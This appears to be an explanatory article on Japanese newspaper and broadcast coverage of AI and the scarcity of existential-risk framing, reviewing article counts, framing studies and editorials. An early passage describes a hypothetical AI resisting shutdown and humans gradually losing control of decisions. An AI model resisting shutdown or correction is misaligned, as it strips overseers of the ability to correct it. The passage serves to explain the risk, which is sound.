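# Japanese news coverage of AI and the scarcity of existential-risk framing

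## What is existential-risk framing, and who produces the news in Japan?

Japanese newspapers and broadcasters have mostly reported artificial intelligence (AI) and robots as a solution to slow growth, an ageing population and a labour shortage. They have given much less coverage to the idea that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently deprive humans of control over their future. Researchers call that possibility an existential risk. Existential-risk framing is reporting that discusses AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival, whether or not the writer agrees that it is one.

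### Existential risk, present harm and job loss

An existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. The term also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but here it refers only to the risk from AI.

People who worry about existential risk from AI often describe a failure of control. Developers build a system that outperforms people at planning, science and persuasion, but fail to give it the goals they intended. Being switched off would get in the way of almost any goal, so the system would tend to resist it, and if it were capable enough, nobody could overrule it. Control could also be lost gradually and without conflict, as companies, armies and governments hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take the decisions back. The result could be extinction, but a world in which people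 survive and never again decide what happens to them also meets the definition.

The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which a society can recover. A cyberattack that left a country without electricity for a month would not count, and neither does the damage AI already does, such as fraud with cloned voices, false information and the copying of articles and drawings without permission. These harms have victims whom a reporter can interview, and courts and regulators know roughly how to deal with them. Existential risk is a forecast about systems more capable than today's, so a reporter has mainly arguments and expert opinion to go on.

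Job loss is also distinct from existential risk. It could be very large, and much of the reporting on it is forecast too, but a country with mass unemployment still has a government that can tax, retrain, subsidise or forbid. An article about redundancies at a call centre is therefore gloomy about AI without being about existential risk, so a count of "negative" articles does not show how many concern humanity's survival. Some writers argue that people who lose their economic role will eventually lose their political power too, and an article that makes this further argument counts as existential-risk framing.

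### What a frame is

A frame is the angle a news story takes: what the issue is, what caused it and what to do about it. The facts can stay the same while the frame changes. Suppose the health ministry announces ¥20 billion in subsidies for care homes that buy robots to lift residents and watch over them at night. (Neither the event nor any detail in the leads below is real.) The opportunity frame presents AI or robots mainly as a source of growth, labour or national strength, and a reporter who adopts it might begin like this:

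> Care homes that cannot fill their night shifts will get help from robots next spring. The health ministry announced ¥20 billion in subsidies on Tuesday, and expects Japanese robot makers to find buyers abroad as populations in other countries age.

The present-harm frame is for damage that AI already does:

> Care homes will receive ¥20 billion to install robots that film residents in their sleep, the health ministry announced on Tuesday. Last month footage from a similar machine turned up on a video site, and the resident's family is suing.

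And with existential-risk framing:

> The health ministry announced a ¥20 billion plan on Tuesday to use AI for monitoring at thousands of bedsides. Some of the scientists who developed the technology fear that humans will permanently lose control of more powerful versions, and that humanity may not survive.

In the opportunity lead, the problem is an unstaffed night shift, the cause is demography, and the remedy is more machines. In the present-harm lead, the problem is a data leak, the cause is a careless manufacturer, and the remedy is a privacy rule or a damages award. The existential-risk lead uses the subsidy only as an occasion to raise the topic. The cause lies in laboratories far from any care home, and the remedy would be some limit on how powerful AI systems become, which a health ministry cannot set.

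That last lead also reads as forced. Nothing in the announcement suggests extinction, so the reporter has to bring in the danger from another source, such as a scientist, a foreign statement or a book. The absence of existential risk from stories about care robots is therefore not strong evidence of anything. Stories about a prominent scientist's warning, or about a law on the most advanced systems, are more useful to check because a reporter has to choose to leave the subject out of them.

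A writer can use existential-risk framing without believing that the risk is real. A column that dismisses talk of extinction as science fiction counts, because it still treats extinction as a question about AI. An interview about machines cleverer than people does not count if it covers only productivity. Many articles mix frames, and a warning may appear in the headline or only in one sentence near the end. Anyone counting frames has to decide which of these to record, so two careful researchers can get different totals from the same newspapers.

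### The newspapers

Japan's five national daily newspapers are the Yomiuri, the Asahi, the Mainichi, the Sankei and the business daily Nikkei. The Yomiuri long had the highest circulation of any newspaper in the world. Its circulation was more than 10 million copies in 2010 and fell below 5 million in June 2026. The audited figures in the table come from 広告代理店の未来を考えるブログ's *新聞発行部数ランキング2026* (2026), a circulation ranking on a blog about the advertising trade.

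| Newspaper | Copies, June 2026 | Change on a year earlier | General leaning | Linked television network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yomiuri | 4,997,651 | −8.2% | conservative | Nippon TV |
| Asahi | 3,059,598 | −5.4% | liberal | TV Asahi |
| Nikkei | 1,173,206 | −8.9% | conservative, business | TV Tokyo |
| Mainichi | 1,054,237 | −13.0% | liberal | TBS (a looser tie) |
| Sankei | 740,939 | −7.2% | conservative | Fuji TV |

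Together the five national newspapers have a circulation of about 11 million copies. あべ (2026), who works for the newspaper publishers' association, gives a total of 24.9 million copies for its 104 member papers in October 2025, down 6.6% from a year earlier. The five account for a little under half of that total.

Nihon Shinbun Kyokai's *Circulation and Diffusion Rate*, the same association's long-run series, gives a higher total of 28.2 million copies for 2025 because it counts a joint subscription to a morning and an evening edition as two copies. By that measure, circulation has fallen by about three-fifths since 2000, when it was 71.9 million. The Asahi reports a similar decline. According to 伊藤 (2026), in *【朝日新聞が1万字回答（第1回）】朝刊部数は20年前の4割まで激減､デジタルも伸び悩み…新聞経営の厳しい現実*, the newspaper told the business magazine Toyo Keizai that its morning edition now sells 40% of what it sold 20 years ago and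 half of what it sold ten years ago.

Even these figures probably overstate how many copies reach readers. Auditors count the copies that publishers sell to local delivery shops, and some shop owners have gone to court, alleging that publishers forced surplus copies on them. But people also see newspaper reporting outside the copies delivered to their homes. *新聞×ネットの広告シナジーが創出する新しい価値* (2026), 日本新聞協会's survey of 1,200 people aged 15 to 79 in autumn 2025, found that one in two was in regular contact with newspaper media. The association's advertising committee ran the survey to win over advertisers, so it had an incentive to define contact broadly.

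Only 9% of people in Japan pay for online news, according to the Reuters Institute's country profile *Japan* (2026). Nikkei is the exception among the publishers, with 1.21 million digital subscribers, nearly as many as it has in print. The Asahi has had around 300,000 for years, and the Yomiuri offers its digital edition only to people who also buy the paper. Nikkei probably matters more in AI coverage than its circulation suggests, because it is the paper managers and investors read. It also owns the *Financial Times* and publishes some of that paper's articles in Japanese, which gives Japanese business readers direct access to foreign debates about AI.

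Outside the big cities, the usual newspaper is regional. The Chunichi Shimbun of Nagoya and its sister paper in Tokyo together sell roughly 1.6 million copies, more than Nikkei or the Mainichi. The Hokkaido Shimbun sells about 700,000 copies in Hokkaido alone, about as many as the Sankei sells nationwide. Regional papers use their own reporters to cover their prefectures and rely heavily on news agencies for other news.

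### Agencies, broadcasters and Yahoo!

Japan's main news agency is Kyodo, a non-profit cooperative of newspapers and the public broadcaster NHK. Its smaller rival, Jiji, is a company that also sells news to businesses and government offices. Stories that agencies supply to other outlets are called wire copy. When Kyodo sends out a story about AI, dozens of regional papers may print it the same morning, some of them word for word. An editor at Kyodo can therefore have more influence than the editor of any single paper over what people read about a foreign scientist's warning. A study that covers only the five national newspapers misses this influence.

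Household fees fund NHK, the most trusted news brand in the Reuters Institute's survey. The five big commercial networks all have ties of varying strength to a national newspaper. The Yomiuri group is the leading shareholder in Nippon TV, while Fuji TV and the Sankei belong to one media group. TV Tokyo's parent company publishes Nikkei's annual results in its notices to investors (Japan IR, *Notice Regarding the Financial Results of Our ‘Other Affiliated Companies’*, 2026). It classes Nikkei as an "other affiliated company", the accounting term for a firm with a large enough stake to influence the company reporting it. A newspaper and a television channel with a shared owner may cover AI differently, but they are not fully independent observations.

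Television audiences are ageing, as are newspaper readers. In 2024, only people over 60 spent more time watching live television than using the internet, according to government figures cited by the Reuters Institute. The commercial networks' joint streaming service, TVer, has 44 million users a month, but it mainly offers drama and entertainment.

Younger people get much of their news through Yahoo! News or LINE News, the news service of Japan's dominant messaging app. LY Corporation now runs both. They publish some journalism of their own but mostly carry work from newspapers, agencies, broadcasters, magazines and sports papers. Yahoo!'s editors pick a handful of headlines for the top of the portal. An article that the Mainichi put on an inside page can reach an enormous audience this way, while a front-page analysis behind Nikkei's paywall may reach hardly anyone beyond its subscribers.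 A count of published articles therefore measures what newsrooms produce, not how much of it people see.

The companies that report on AI also use it. According to the Reuters Institute, the Asahi's chief executive, Katsu Tsunoda, has spoken of "pivoting entirely toward AI integration", and the paper's science reporters use AI to summarise research papers. Tsunoda leaves gathering first-hand information to human reporters.

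### Why English-language outlets are a poor guide

Foreign researchers and journalists who want to know how the Japanese media treat AI often turn to The Japan Times, Japan's best-known English-language daily, or Japan Today, a free news site. Both are easy to search for people who don't read Japanese, but their readers are largely foreign residents and people overseas, and their coverage poorly represents the Japanese-language press.

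Much of the news on outlets such as Japan Today is wire copy from foreign agencies such as Reuters, AFP and the Associated Press. A reporter in San Francisco may have written a Japan Today article about human extinction for clients worldwide. Counting such articles as Japanese coverage attributes a foreign frame to a Japanese newsroom, and probably overestimates how common existential-risk framing is in Japanese news. Relying on these outlets can also lead to an underestimate, because they carry little of what appears in Japanese opinion pages, weekly magazines and television discussion programmes. A Japanese philosopher's essay on superintelligence, for example, could easily go unnoticed.

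The national newspapers' own English services are closer to the original. The Yomiuri publishes The Japan News, the Asahi and the Mainichi have English websites, and Nikkei runs Nikkei Asia, which has its own reporters. These services are useful for reading a particular editorial in translation, but article counts based on them are subject to selection bias because editors choose what to translate with foreign readers in mind.

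"Existential risk" has no settled Japanese translation. The literal one, *jitsuzonteki risuku*, borrows its adjective from existentialist philosophy and can sound to a newcomer like a reference to it, so writers also use phrases that mean "risk to survival" or "the destruction of humankind". A search for one fixed phrase will therefore miss relevant articles. Another common word in this area is *bōsō*, "running out of control", but searching for it will return many irrelevant articles because it also describes runaway cars and misbehaving chatbots.

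### The puzzle

Japan has national newspapers with science and technology desks, a trusted public broadcaster and two domestic news agencies, and all of them report on AI constantly. Warnings that AI could destroy humanity have been prominent in the American and British press since 2023. But the idea rarely appeared in Japanese coverage, at least until the autumn of 2026. There are four possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

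One explanation is that decades of comics and films about kindly robots, above all Astro Boy, have taught Japanese audiences to expect a helper rather than the threat that others expect. Another is the influence of press clubs (*kisha* clubs), the standing groups of reporters from member news organisations at ministries, police forces and business bodies, and of newsroom routines that favour announcements by officials and companies. A third possibility is that few people or organisations in Japan argue publicly that AI endangers humanity, so reporters have hardly anyone in the country to quote. The last is that Japan wants AI to succeed because it is short of workers and anxious about its industrial standing, and that its government, companies and news media talk about the technology accordingly.

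## How did Japanese newspapers and broadcasters cover AI and robots before ChatGPT?

The longest record of Japanese press coverage of AI is a count of newspaper articles from 1956, the year the term "artificial intelligence" came into use, to June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Shigeo Kawashima, a researcher in information ethics, published the fullest version in *AI・ロボット・サイボーグに対する社会的眼差しの変化と夢* (2020), a book chapter on how Japanese society's view of AI, robots and cyborgs has changed.

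Kawashima chose the Yomiuri and the Asahi because they had the largest circulations, and added Nikkei because he expected it to discuss AI in business terms. He searched each paper's own database for one word per topic: 人工知能 (*jinkō chinō*, "artificial intelligence") for AI, and the Japanese words for "robot" and "cyborg". He left out the regional pages, which the databases began to include at different dates. He ran the searches on 30 June 2020 and doubled the article count for that half-year to estimate the 2020 total. The 2020 figure is the weakest in the series because the pandemic dominated the news in those months.

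### AI in the newspapers, 1956 to 2020

Histories of AI usually describe three research booms: one from the late 1950s through the 1960s, one in the 1980s and one that began in the 2010s. The Japanese press barely covered the first. Kawashima found almost no articles on AI from the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s. He points out that Japanese households were only starting to buy washing machines in 1956, and that most people would have struggled to picture a thinking computer. Yet a 1960 book produced under the Science and Technology Agency forecast electronic housekeepers, driverless cars and the use of AI in lawmaking, the courts and public administration.

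Kawashima found that Japanese newspapers of the 1960s identified Astro Boy, whose television series drew large audiences, as a robot but seldom emphasised it, and that they did not use the term "artificial intelligence". This bears on the popular idea that the Japanese learned to trust AI from him. The newspapers mostly wrote about the series as part of the growth of television animation. A Yomiuri article of July 1963 reported that its success had spurred Toei's animation studio and others to start making their own programmes. Some children who watched the series became AI researchers, but Kawashima concludes that society as a whole did not associate Astro Boy with AI. If he shaped later reporting on AI, the influence must have come through people who remembered him rather than through newspapers of the time.

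Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer kills members of the crew, opened in Japan in 1968, but few newspaper articles discussed the computer. Kawashima's example, a piece from that year on the "laments and pride" of computers, did not use the term "artificial intelligence" either. He also found a Nikkei article from December 1984 that mentioned the film's AI, but its headline was about AI's rapid progress towards practical use.

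The first real surge in coverage began in the mid-1980s, when the number of articles rose in all three papers. Nikkei published the most. The fashionable technology was the expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge and applies logical rules to it. Companies hoped to use them for pension advice, medical diagnosis and finding faults in machinery. The government was also backing the Fifth Generation Computer project, a national attempt to build a new type of computer for AI. Kawashima connects the surge with the confidence of the period. Japanese memory chips had taken over the world market, and the Nikkei share index rose from 10,000 in 1984 to 38,915 in 1989.

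Coverage began to shrink around 1989 and stayed low until 2012. It increased only slightly in response to IBM's Deep Blue beating the world chess champion in 1997, Sony launching its robot dog AIBO in 1999, and the release of the Hollywood films *A.I.* in 2001 and *I, Robot* in 2004.

Coverage climbed steeply in 2014. Within a few years the three papers were publishing far more about AI than they had in the 1980s, and the total peaked in 2018. This time no economic boom explained the increase. Kawashima suggests that people who used search engines, machine translation and voice recognition every day found AI easier to imagine.

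The number of articles fell from 2019 onward, which Kawashima thinks may be because the subject had saturated the press. The fall may also be partly an artefact of his search term, 人工知能. Newspapers used to write "人工知能（AI）", but once readers knew the abbreviation, reporters could write just "AI", and his search misses those articles. Kawashima checked that adding the English phrase "artificial intelligence" made no difference to the results, but that search would also miss articles that use only "AI". The undercount probably grew over time, so the 2018 peak is less certain than the rise before it.

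### Robots in the newspapers

Robots got more coverage than AI for most of this period, and AI overtook them only in recent years, according to Kawashima's report on the research grant that supported part of his work. Robots also appeared in the press earlier. The earliest article in Kawashima's search results, from the Yomiuri in April 1906, described a mechanical man on show in Berlin that could walk, ride a bicycle and write its name. The word "robot" did not exist yet, and the article turns up only because someone later added it as a keyword. In 1923 the Tokyo Asahi introduced its readers to *R.U.R.*, the Czech play in which the word originated. In the play, artificial workers rebel and wipe out the human race. It was staged in Japan in 1924. Even so, robots were rare in the news for decades. Kawashima's search found 21 articles in the Yomiuri and eight in the Asahi for 1931, the height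 of an early robot craze.

Regular coverage of robots began in the 1980s, when Japanese factories were installing industrial robots in large numbers. People called 1980 "year one" of the robot. The number of Nikkei articles about robots jumped in 1982 and then stayed at around 300 a year for three decades. In the Yomiuri and the Asahi, the number grew gradually from about 1980 and first peaked in 2005, when a World Expo in Aichi featured robots, though the counts cannot establish that the Expo was the reason. All three papers wrote more about robots again after 2014, as AI coverage also rose, and less from 2019.

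Kawashima attributes Nikkei's early jump in robot coverage to the industrial robot's importance for business and management. The two general newspapers did not react in the same way. In Nikkei, at least, robots seem to have first become routine news as factory equipment.

### Nikkei's front page, 2000 to 2018

A second study avoids the problem of the missing abbreviation, but covers only one newspaper. In *単語分散表現を用いた時系列データによる AI ブーム分析* (2020), Hiroki Tanioka of Tokushima University analysed about 45,000 articles from the front page of Nikkei's morning edition to find out when vocabulary related to AI became common there. Tanioka used word embeddings to decide which words were related.

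A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, in this case 300 of them, which software derives from the words that tend to appear near it. Words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two words with lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Tanioka compared words with 人工知能 ("artificial intelligence") using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. He took them from a model that other researchers had trained on a large collection of Japanese web pages. A similarity score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the words have little in common. He kept the words that scored above 0.55 and counted how often they appeared in Nikkei's headlines and articles. He found ten terms, including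 "robot", "computer", "machine learning" and "AI".

In 2000 "computer" alone made up 72% of these mentions. Its share had fallen to 42% by 2004, and the total number of mentions then barely changed for about ten years. Mentions of "robot" began to rise around 2014, followed by "AI" and 人工知能. "Machine learning" first appeared in 2015. Mentions of AI multiplied between 2016 and 2018, and by the end of the period "AI", 人工知能 and "robot" accounted for 94% of the total. Tanioka puts the turning point at around 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest, but his Nikkei figures hardly change until 2014, when Kawashima's counts also begin to rise sharply.

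Nikkei's coverage also grew much faster than public interest, as measured by Google searches. Tanioka argues that AI had begun to look like a new source of labour and that business responded. He notes that the increase coincided with a 2016 economy ministry projection of the jobs that AI would destroy and create. This is plausible, but the only evidence is the timing. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo also beat one of the world's best players of Go, a game with a huge following in Japan. Word counts cannot separate the effect of the projection from that of the match.

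### What the articles were about

Article counts measure how much attention a subject received but don't show what the writers thought of it. An article about a robot that lifts patients counts the same as one about a robot that kills its owner. Counts can also include articles that aren't about the technology, as Kawashima's results for "cyborg" show. No newspaper published more than 22 such articles in any year, and most of those concerned comics, animation and films. Others used the word for racehorses, cars, sports teams or athletes with superhuman stamina.

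An earlier study by Kawashima, *Change over time in the discourse on artificial intelligence* (2016), examined the content of AI articles from the same three newspapers. It used correspondence analysis, a statistical technique that places words and periods on one map, with each word close to the periods in which it is unusually common. Each boom had its own vocabulary, but some of what people wrote about AI in the 2010s resembled discussions from the 1980s. A second paper, in 2017, extended the work to robots. It appeared in the journal of Japan's main academic society for AI, in an issue with a special feature called "Artificial Intelligence from Mass Media's Eyes", according to the society's list *Past journals (2017)*.

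A map of this kind shows which words distinguish one decade from another, but not what share of articles warned of danger, let alone extinction. Measuring that share requires reading and classifying the articles. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) did this for 30 years of the *New York Times*. Paid online workers marked each mention of AI as optimistic or pessimistic and recorded specific hopes and fears, including "losing control of AI". The study found that this fear had become more common in the last few years of the period. No comparable study of Japanese newspapers before ChatGPT appears to exist, so the share of their coverage that framed AI as an existential risk is unknown.

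Tanioka's study does not fill the gap either. Among the 100 words most similar to 人工知能 (artificial intelligence), "robot weapon" ranked 50th and "technological singularity" 88th, but he did not count them in Nikkei because both scored below the 0.55 cut-off. The list came from a model trained on web pages, so it is not evidence about newspapers.

### Talk of the singularity and of AI takeover

The singularity is the hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and progress accelerates beyond human control or prediction. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted it for 2045, and the term and the date circulated widely in Japan in the second half of the 2010s. *AIをどう見るか* (公文 and 羽木, 2016), a paper for the think tank NIRA, mentions it in the first paragraph, along with the fear that AI would replace intellectual work. By 2019 the singularity was familiar enough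 for Kawashima to co-write a paperback on AI ethics that criticised the idea.

The most direct account of the media comes from Kumiko Shimada's 2017 essay on how citizens should respond to AI, *AI 技術革新と科学情報過程論*. Shimada wrote that "AI threat" arguments were causing a public stir, and accused the mass media of feeding people's anxiety. She quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could mean the end of the human race. Her source was a December 2014 report on a Japanese news site. Reporting such a warning counts as existential-risk framing, so Japanese readers could find the idea in the news eight years before ChatGPT, although the warning came from Britain.

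Shimada did not count or analyse any news articles, so her essay does not show how often such coverage appeared. She also accused the media of advertising AI as accurate and all-powerful. Her essay gives far more space to unemployment than to extinction. It cites the forecast by two Oxford researchers that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, and lists occupations that might vanish, from bank loan officers to watch repairers. She mentions the singularity as part of the bright future that some experts were predicting, in which machines do the work while people live on a basic income. A search for "singularity" would therefore return cheerful articles as well as frightening ones.

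Schoolchildren seem to have picked up mainly the part about jobs. When Tanioka gave talks on AI at high schools in Tokushima in 2018 and 2019, pupils often asked him whether AI would take people's jobs. He told them that existing systems could replace only parts of human intelligence and that there was no need to worry for now. This is an anecdote from one prefecture, but it fits Shimada's emphasis.

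On television, NHK's documentary series *人工知能 天使か悪魔か* ("Artificial Intelligence: Angel or Devil?") ran in the prime-time slot NHK Special from 2016 to 2018. The first programme followed Yoshiharu Habu, one of the greatest players of the Japanese chess game shogi, as he met AI researchers. The second, in 2017, featured the defeat of a reigning shogi champion by the program Ponanza, and the third covered AI that makes predictions about people's lives. NHK clearly did not present AI only as good news, but "devil" can refer to a lost job or an unfair decision as easily as to the end of humanity. There seems to be no published analysis of how much time the series gave to each of these dangers. There is also no long-run count of AI stories in television news to compare with Kawashima's.

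By the end of the period, "AI threat" had become a label for a mixed set of worries. 栗原, an AI researcher at Keio University, set out to sort through them in *AI 脅威論の正体と人と AI との共生* (2021), a paper in a journal of the communications ministry. The paper opens with biased training data, lost jobs, autonomous weapons and the ethics of recreating the dead. The last refers to NHK's 2019 New Year's Eve show, which featured an AI version of the singer Hibari Misora, who died in 1989. Human extinction is not in that opening list.

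## What do content studies say about opportunity framing in Japanese coverage?

Content studies mostly support the view that Japanese news presents new technology as an opportunity, but few of them examine AI in Japanese-language newspapers. The most direct comparison with the Western press is about robots and uses an English-language newspaper to represent Japan. Two small studies look at Japanese editorials on AI policy. The most detailed figures on framing in the national newspapers concern genetic modification, regenerative medicine and brain science.

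### Social robots in four newspapers

In *Social Robotics in Eastern and Western Newspapers* (2021), De Boer, Jansen and colleagues tested the common belief that Asian countries are more positive about robots than Western ones. They studied coverage of social robots, machines built to interact with people, such as a companion for an older person. They searched the archives of The Japan Times, China Daily, The Guardian and The New York Times for "social robot", and for articles containing both "social" and a word beginning with "robot". They then picked 30 articles at random from each newspaper, for a total of 120 dating from 2009 to 2018.

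Five coders read the headlines and text and recorded whether the tone towards social robots was positive, negative or neutral. They also recorded which types of consequences came up: social, economic, moral, fairness and equality, health and safety, or other. Each type had a positive and a negative version, and one article could contain several. The positive economic frame, in which social robots would bring a benefit such as higher productivity or lower costs, is the closest to the opportunity frame.

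The team used 24 of the articles to check that the coders were applying the rules in the same way. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

Here D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement between the coders and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement that random coding would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was poor in the first round, with values of 0.47 for negative economic frames, 0.35 for negative health and safety frames and 0.10 for positive moral frames. The coders discussed their differences, tightened the definitions and coded again, and every category then reached at least 0.70. They appear to have recoded the same 24 articles, so some of the improvement may have come from discussing those particular articles.

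The final analysis covered 118 items, 60 from the two Asian newspapers and 58 from the two Western ones. The tone was positive in 47 of the Asian items (78%) and 23 of the Western items (40%). If the two groups had the same tone, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand samples (t(116) = 4.71, p < .001).

The published figure for negative tone in the Western newspapers is almost certainly a misprint. The table lists 40 negative items and 18 that were not negative. But 23 positive, 17 neutral and 40 negative items add up to 80, and there were only 58. De Boer and colleagues attribute the mismatch to doubtful cases that fitted no category. A simpler explanation is that someone swapped the two numbers. With 18 negative items, the total is exactly 58. That number also fits another table in the paper, which gives 22 negative items for all four newspapers. The Western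 share would then be 31%, compared with 7% in the Asian newspapers.

The coders also found differences in the consequences the newspapers mentioned. The table leaves out the moral and "other" categories, which hardly ever appeared.

| Consequence of social robots | Asian newspapers (60 items) | Western newspapers (58 items) | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive economic | 28 (47%) | 12 (21%) | yes |
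| Positive social | 39 (65%) | 40 (69%) | no |
| Positive health and safety | 28 (47%) | 30 (52%) | no |
| Positive fairness and equality | 10 (17%) | 8 (14%) | no |
| Negative economic | 10 (17%) | 9 (16%) | no |
| Negative social | 10 (17%) | 22 (38%) | yes |
| Negative health and safety | 5 (8%) | 20 (34%) | yes |
| Negative fairness and equality | 2 (3%) | 11 (19%) | yes |

Economic gains were the only benefit that the Asian newspapers mentioned significantly more often than the Western ones. The Western newspapers mentioned social benefits and health and safety benefits about as often, but they also wrote much more about what could go wrong. The difference in tone therefore seems to come at least as much from the Asian newspapers mentioning fewer drawbacks as from their giving more praise.

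With twelve categories tested, one or two of these differences may look significant by chance. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.4% here. The differences in positive economic frames (p = .003) and negative health and safety frames (p = .001) meet this stricter threshold, but the other two do not.

De Boer and colleagues had also expected the tone to become less positive over time as people saw what robots do badly. The share of positive items did not fall. It was 14 of 26 from 2009 to 2013 and 56 of 92 from 2014 to 2018. With so few early items, only a large change would have been detectable.

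### How much the study shows about Japan

The paper is subtitled "China and (Even) Japan Are Optimistic", but it contains no result for Japan alone. Every figure for the Asian side combines The Japan Times with China Daily, which belongs to China's ruling party.

The published totals allow a rough lower limit on how positive The Japan Times was. If each newspaper supplied 30 of the 60 Asian items, at least 17 of the 30 from The Japan Times (57%) were positive, even if all 30 from China Daily were. That is higher than the Western figure of 40%, but in samples this small the gap could easily be chance. The totals give no lower limit for economic benefits, because all 28 items could have come from China Daily.

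At least one article in The Japan Times used the opportunity frame. The study reproduces a July 2014 report in which Masayoshi Son, the founder of the technology company SoftBank, argued that robots could solve Japan's labour problems. Its example from The Guardian is about a childcare robot at a trade show in California.

Language is a further problem because Asian newspapers in Asian languages may frame robots differently, as De Boer and colleagues acknowledge. The Japan Times also has a distribution partnership with the international edition of The New York Times, one of the two Western newspapers in the comparison.

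The focus on social robots also favours good news, because people design them to be likeable and the coders ignored passages about other machines. If an article did not mention social robots, the coders recorded its tone as neutral, so a frightening report about armed drones would not have counted as negative.

The study also had no category for humans losing control of AI. Coders would have had to record a warning about this as a social harm, a safety problem or "other", and they used the negative "other" category only once, for a Western article. The study therefore cannot show how often any of the four newspapers raised existential risk.

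### International comparisons

Research on news coverage of AI has grown quickly. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviewed 55 peer-reviewed articles published between 2020 and 2025. Several recent comparisons between countries leave out Japan.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the kind of study that would be most useful for Japan. The team collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 115 news sites in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. A language model picked out the articles that described effects of AI, summarised the harmful effects and sorted them by type of risk. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common overall, though Israeli and Indian outlets covered them noticeably less. Japan is not among the six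 countries. The team preferred outlets that publish in English so they could check the results themselves, which excludes nearly all Japanese news.

A 12-country study by Ittefaq and colleagues is larger, with 38,787 articles from 2010 to 2023. Allaham and colleagues group it with research that maps the general themes and sentiment of AI coverage. Such research can show whether a country's newspapers are upbeat, but it does not count the articles about a particular danger. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* compares coverage between 2020 and 2023 in one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. It found the reporting more critical than earlier accounts of media hype had assumed.

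Optimism about AI is common in coverage outside Japan, so a favourable tone would not make Japan unusual. The media-monitoring company Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 37 markets in 2025 and rated 57% of the coverage positive, as Middle East AI News reported in *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. Carma's method differs from that of De Boer and colleagues, so the percentages are not comparable.

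### Newspaper editorials on AI policy

Editorials are a small part of a newspaper, but they are where it openly takes a position. Masaki Maruyama's *An Analysis of Newspaper Editorials Regarding the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) examined how Japanese editorials responded to the national AI strategy, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). The cabinet approved the plan on 23 December 2025, with the aim of making Japan the most "AI-friendly" country in the world.

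Maruyama first counted words and found that the editorials focused on national strategy, economic growth and geopolitical competition, but also repeatedly raised the risks of AI and its malicious use. The first three themes closely match the opportunity frame.

Maruyama then used correspondence analysis, the mapping technique Kawashima had applied to earlier AI coverage. The map's main axis, which marks the strongest contrast between the texts, ran from economic promotion and the use of AI services to strict risk management and regulation. The second axis separated industrial matters, such as skilled staff and corporate infrastructure, from individual rights, safety and security.

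The Yomiuri Shimbun editorial *Aren't AI risks being downplayed too much?*, published in English in October 2025, illustrates the regulatory end of the main axis. Responding to an outline of the plan, the newspaper called for firm legal regulation and cited disinformation and crime. The Yomiuri is conservative, so demands for regulation do not come only from the liberal press.

The map does not show how many editorials took each side, and it cannot show a subject that every editorial left out, because the method analyses only words that appear in the text. Maruyama's abstract does not mention extinction or loss of control, but it refers to "AI risks" in general, which could include both. The abstract is therefore not evidence that the editorials ignored them. It also does not give the number of editorials analysed or name the newspapers that published them.

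The choice of topic probably explains much of the emphasis on growth. The plan is a government strategy for developing and using AI, and an editorial writer can hardly discuss it without mentioning strategy and industry. Editorials about a law that restricts AI sound different, as one would expect.

*EUのAI規制法に関する社説記事のディスコース分析* (Fukumoto, Ishihara and colleagues, 2025) examines nine editorials about the European Union's AI law from five major Japanese newspapers. It uses two methods of close reading, one to identify how a text makes a policy seem justified and one to analyze the text as a story. The editorials justified regulation by telling a story in which rules lead to a safe society. They cited regulation already under way in the United States and Europe, growing public anxiety and the weakness of companies' self-regulation, and appealed to the protection of democracy, copyright and culture.

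These arguments belong mainly to the present-harm frame. They show that leading Japanese newspapers do not simply promote AI, though the newspapers also called for balancing regulation with developing and using the technology. Nine editorials about one foreign law are no more typical of AI coverage than editorials about a growth strategy. Estimating the balance between the two frames would require a sample drawn from all editorials on AI, whatever prompted them.

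### Generative AI and the language of the news

Chen and Hodošček (2026) offer indirect evidence about ordinary news articles in *どのような文が一般社会とも共有されるのか？*, a study of texts from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. To find out which parts of specialist writing on AI resemble what the general public reads, they compared about 94,000 sentences from 1,012 Japanese research documents about AI with some 3.9 million sentences from the Yomiuri and the Asahi.

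Chen and Hodošček compared embeddings of whole sentences, using the cosine measure that Tanioka had applied to single words. They matched each specialist sentence to the most similar newspaper sentence. They then compared the quarter of specialist sentences that had the closest matches to the quarter that had the weakest, and sorted both into topics.

The sentences that most resembled newspaper writing were about medical diagnosis, education, ChatGPT, farming, ethical guidelines, and population decline and labour shortages. Equations and descriptions of how to train a model had no close equivalent in the newspapers. Chen and Hodošček concluded that specialists and the public share an interest in AI's links with industry and society, its products and progress, and its risks.

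The prominence of labour shortages fits the opportunity frame, but the comparison used newspaper articles of every type, not just those about AI. One of the closest matches paired a specialist's sentence about balancing electricity supply and demand with a Yomiuri article about limits on renewable power. A specialist's sentence about AI and labour shortages could similarly match a report on a bus driver shortage that never mentions AI.

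The method also does not identify frames. It matched a specialist's question about whether AI could have emotions to a sentence in the Asahi's interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer. The interview's headline was about the need for international cooperation on AI's risks, but the match depended only on the remark about emotions.

### Coverage of other technologies

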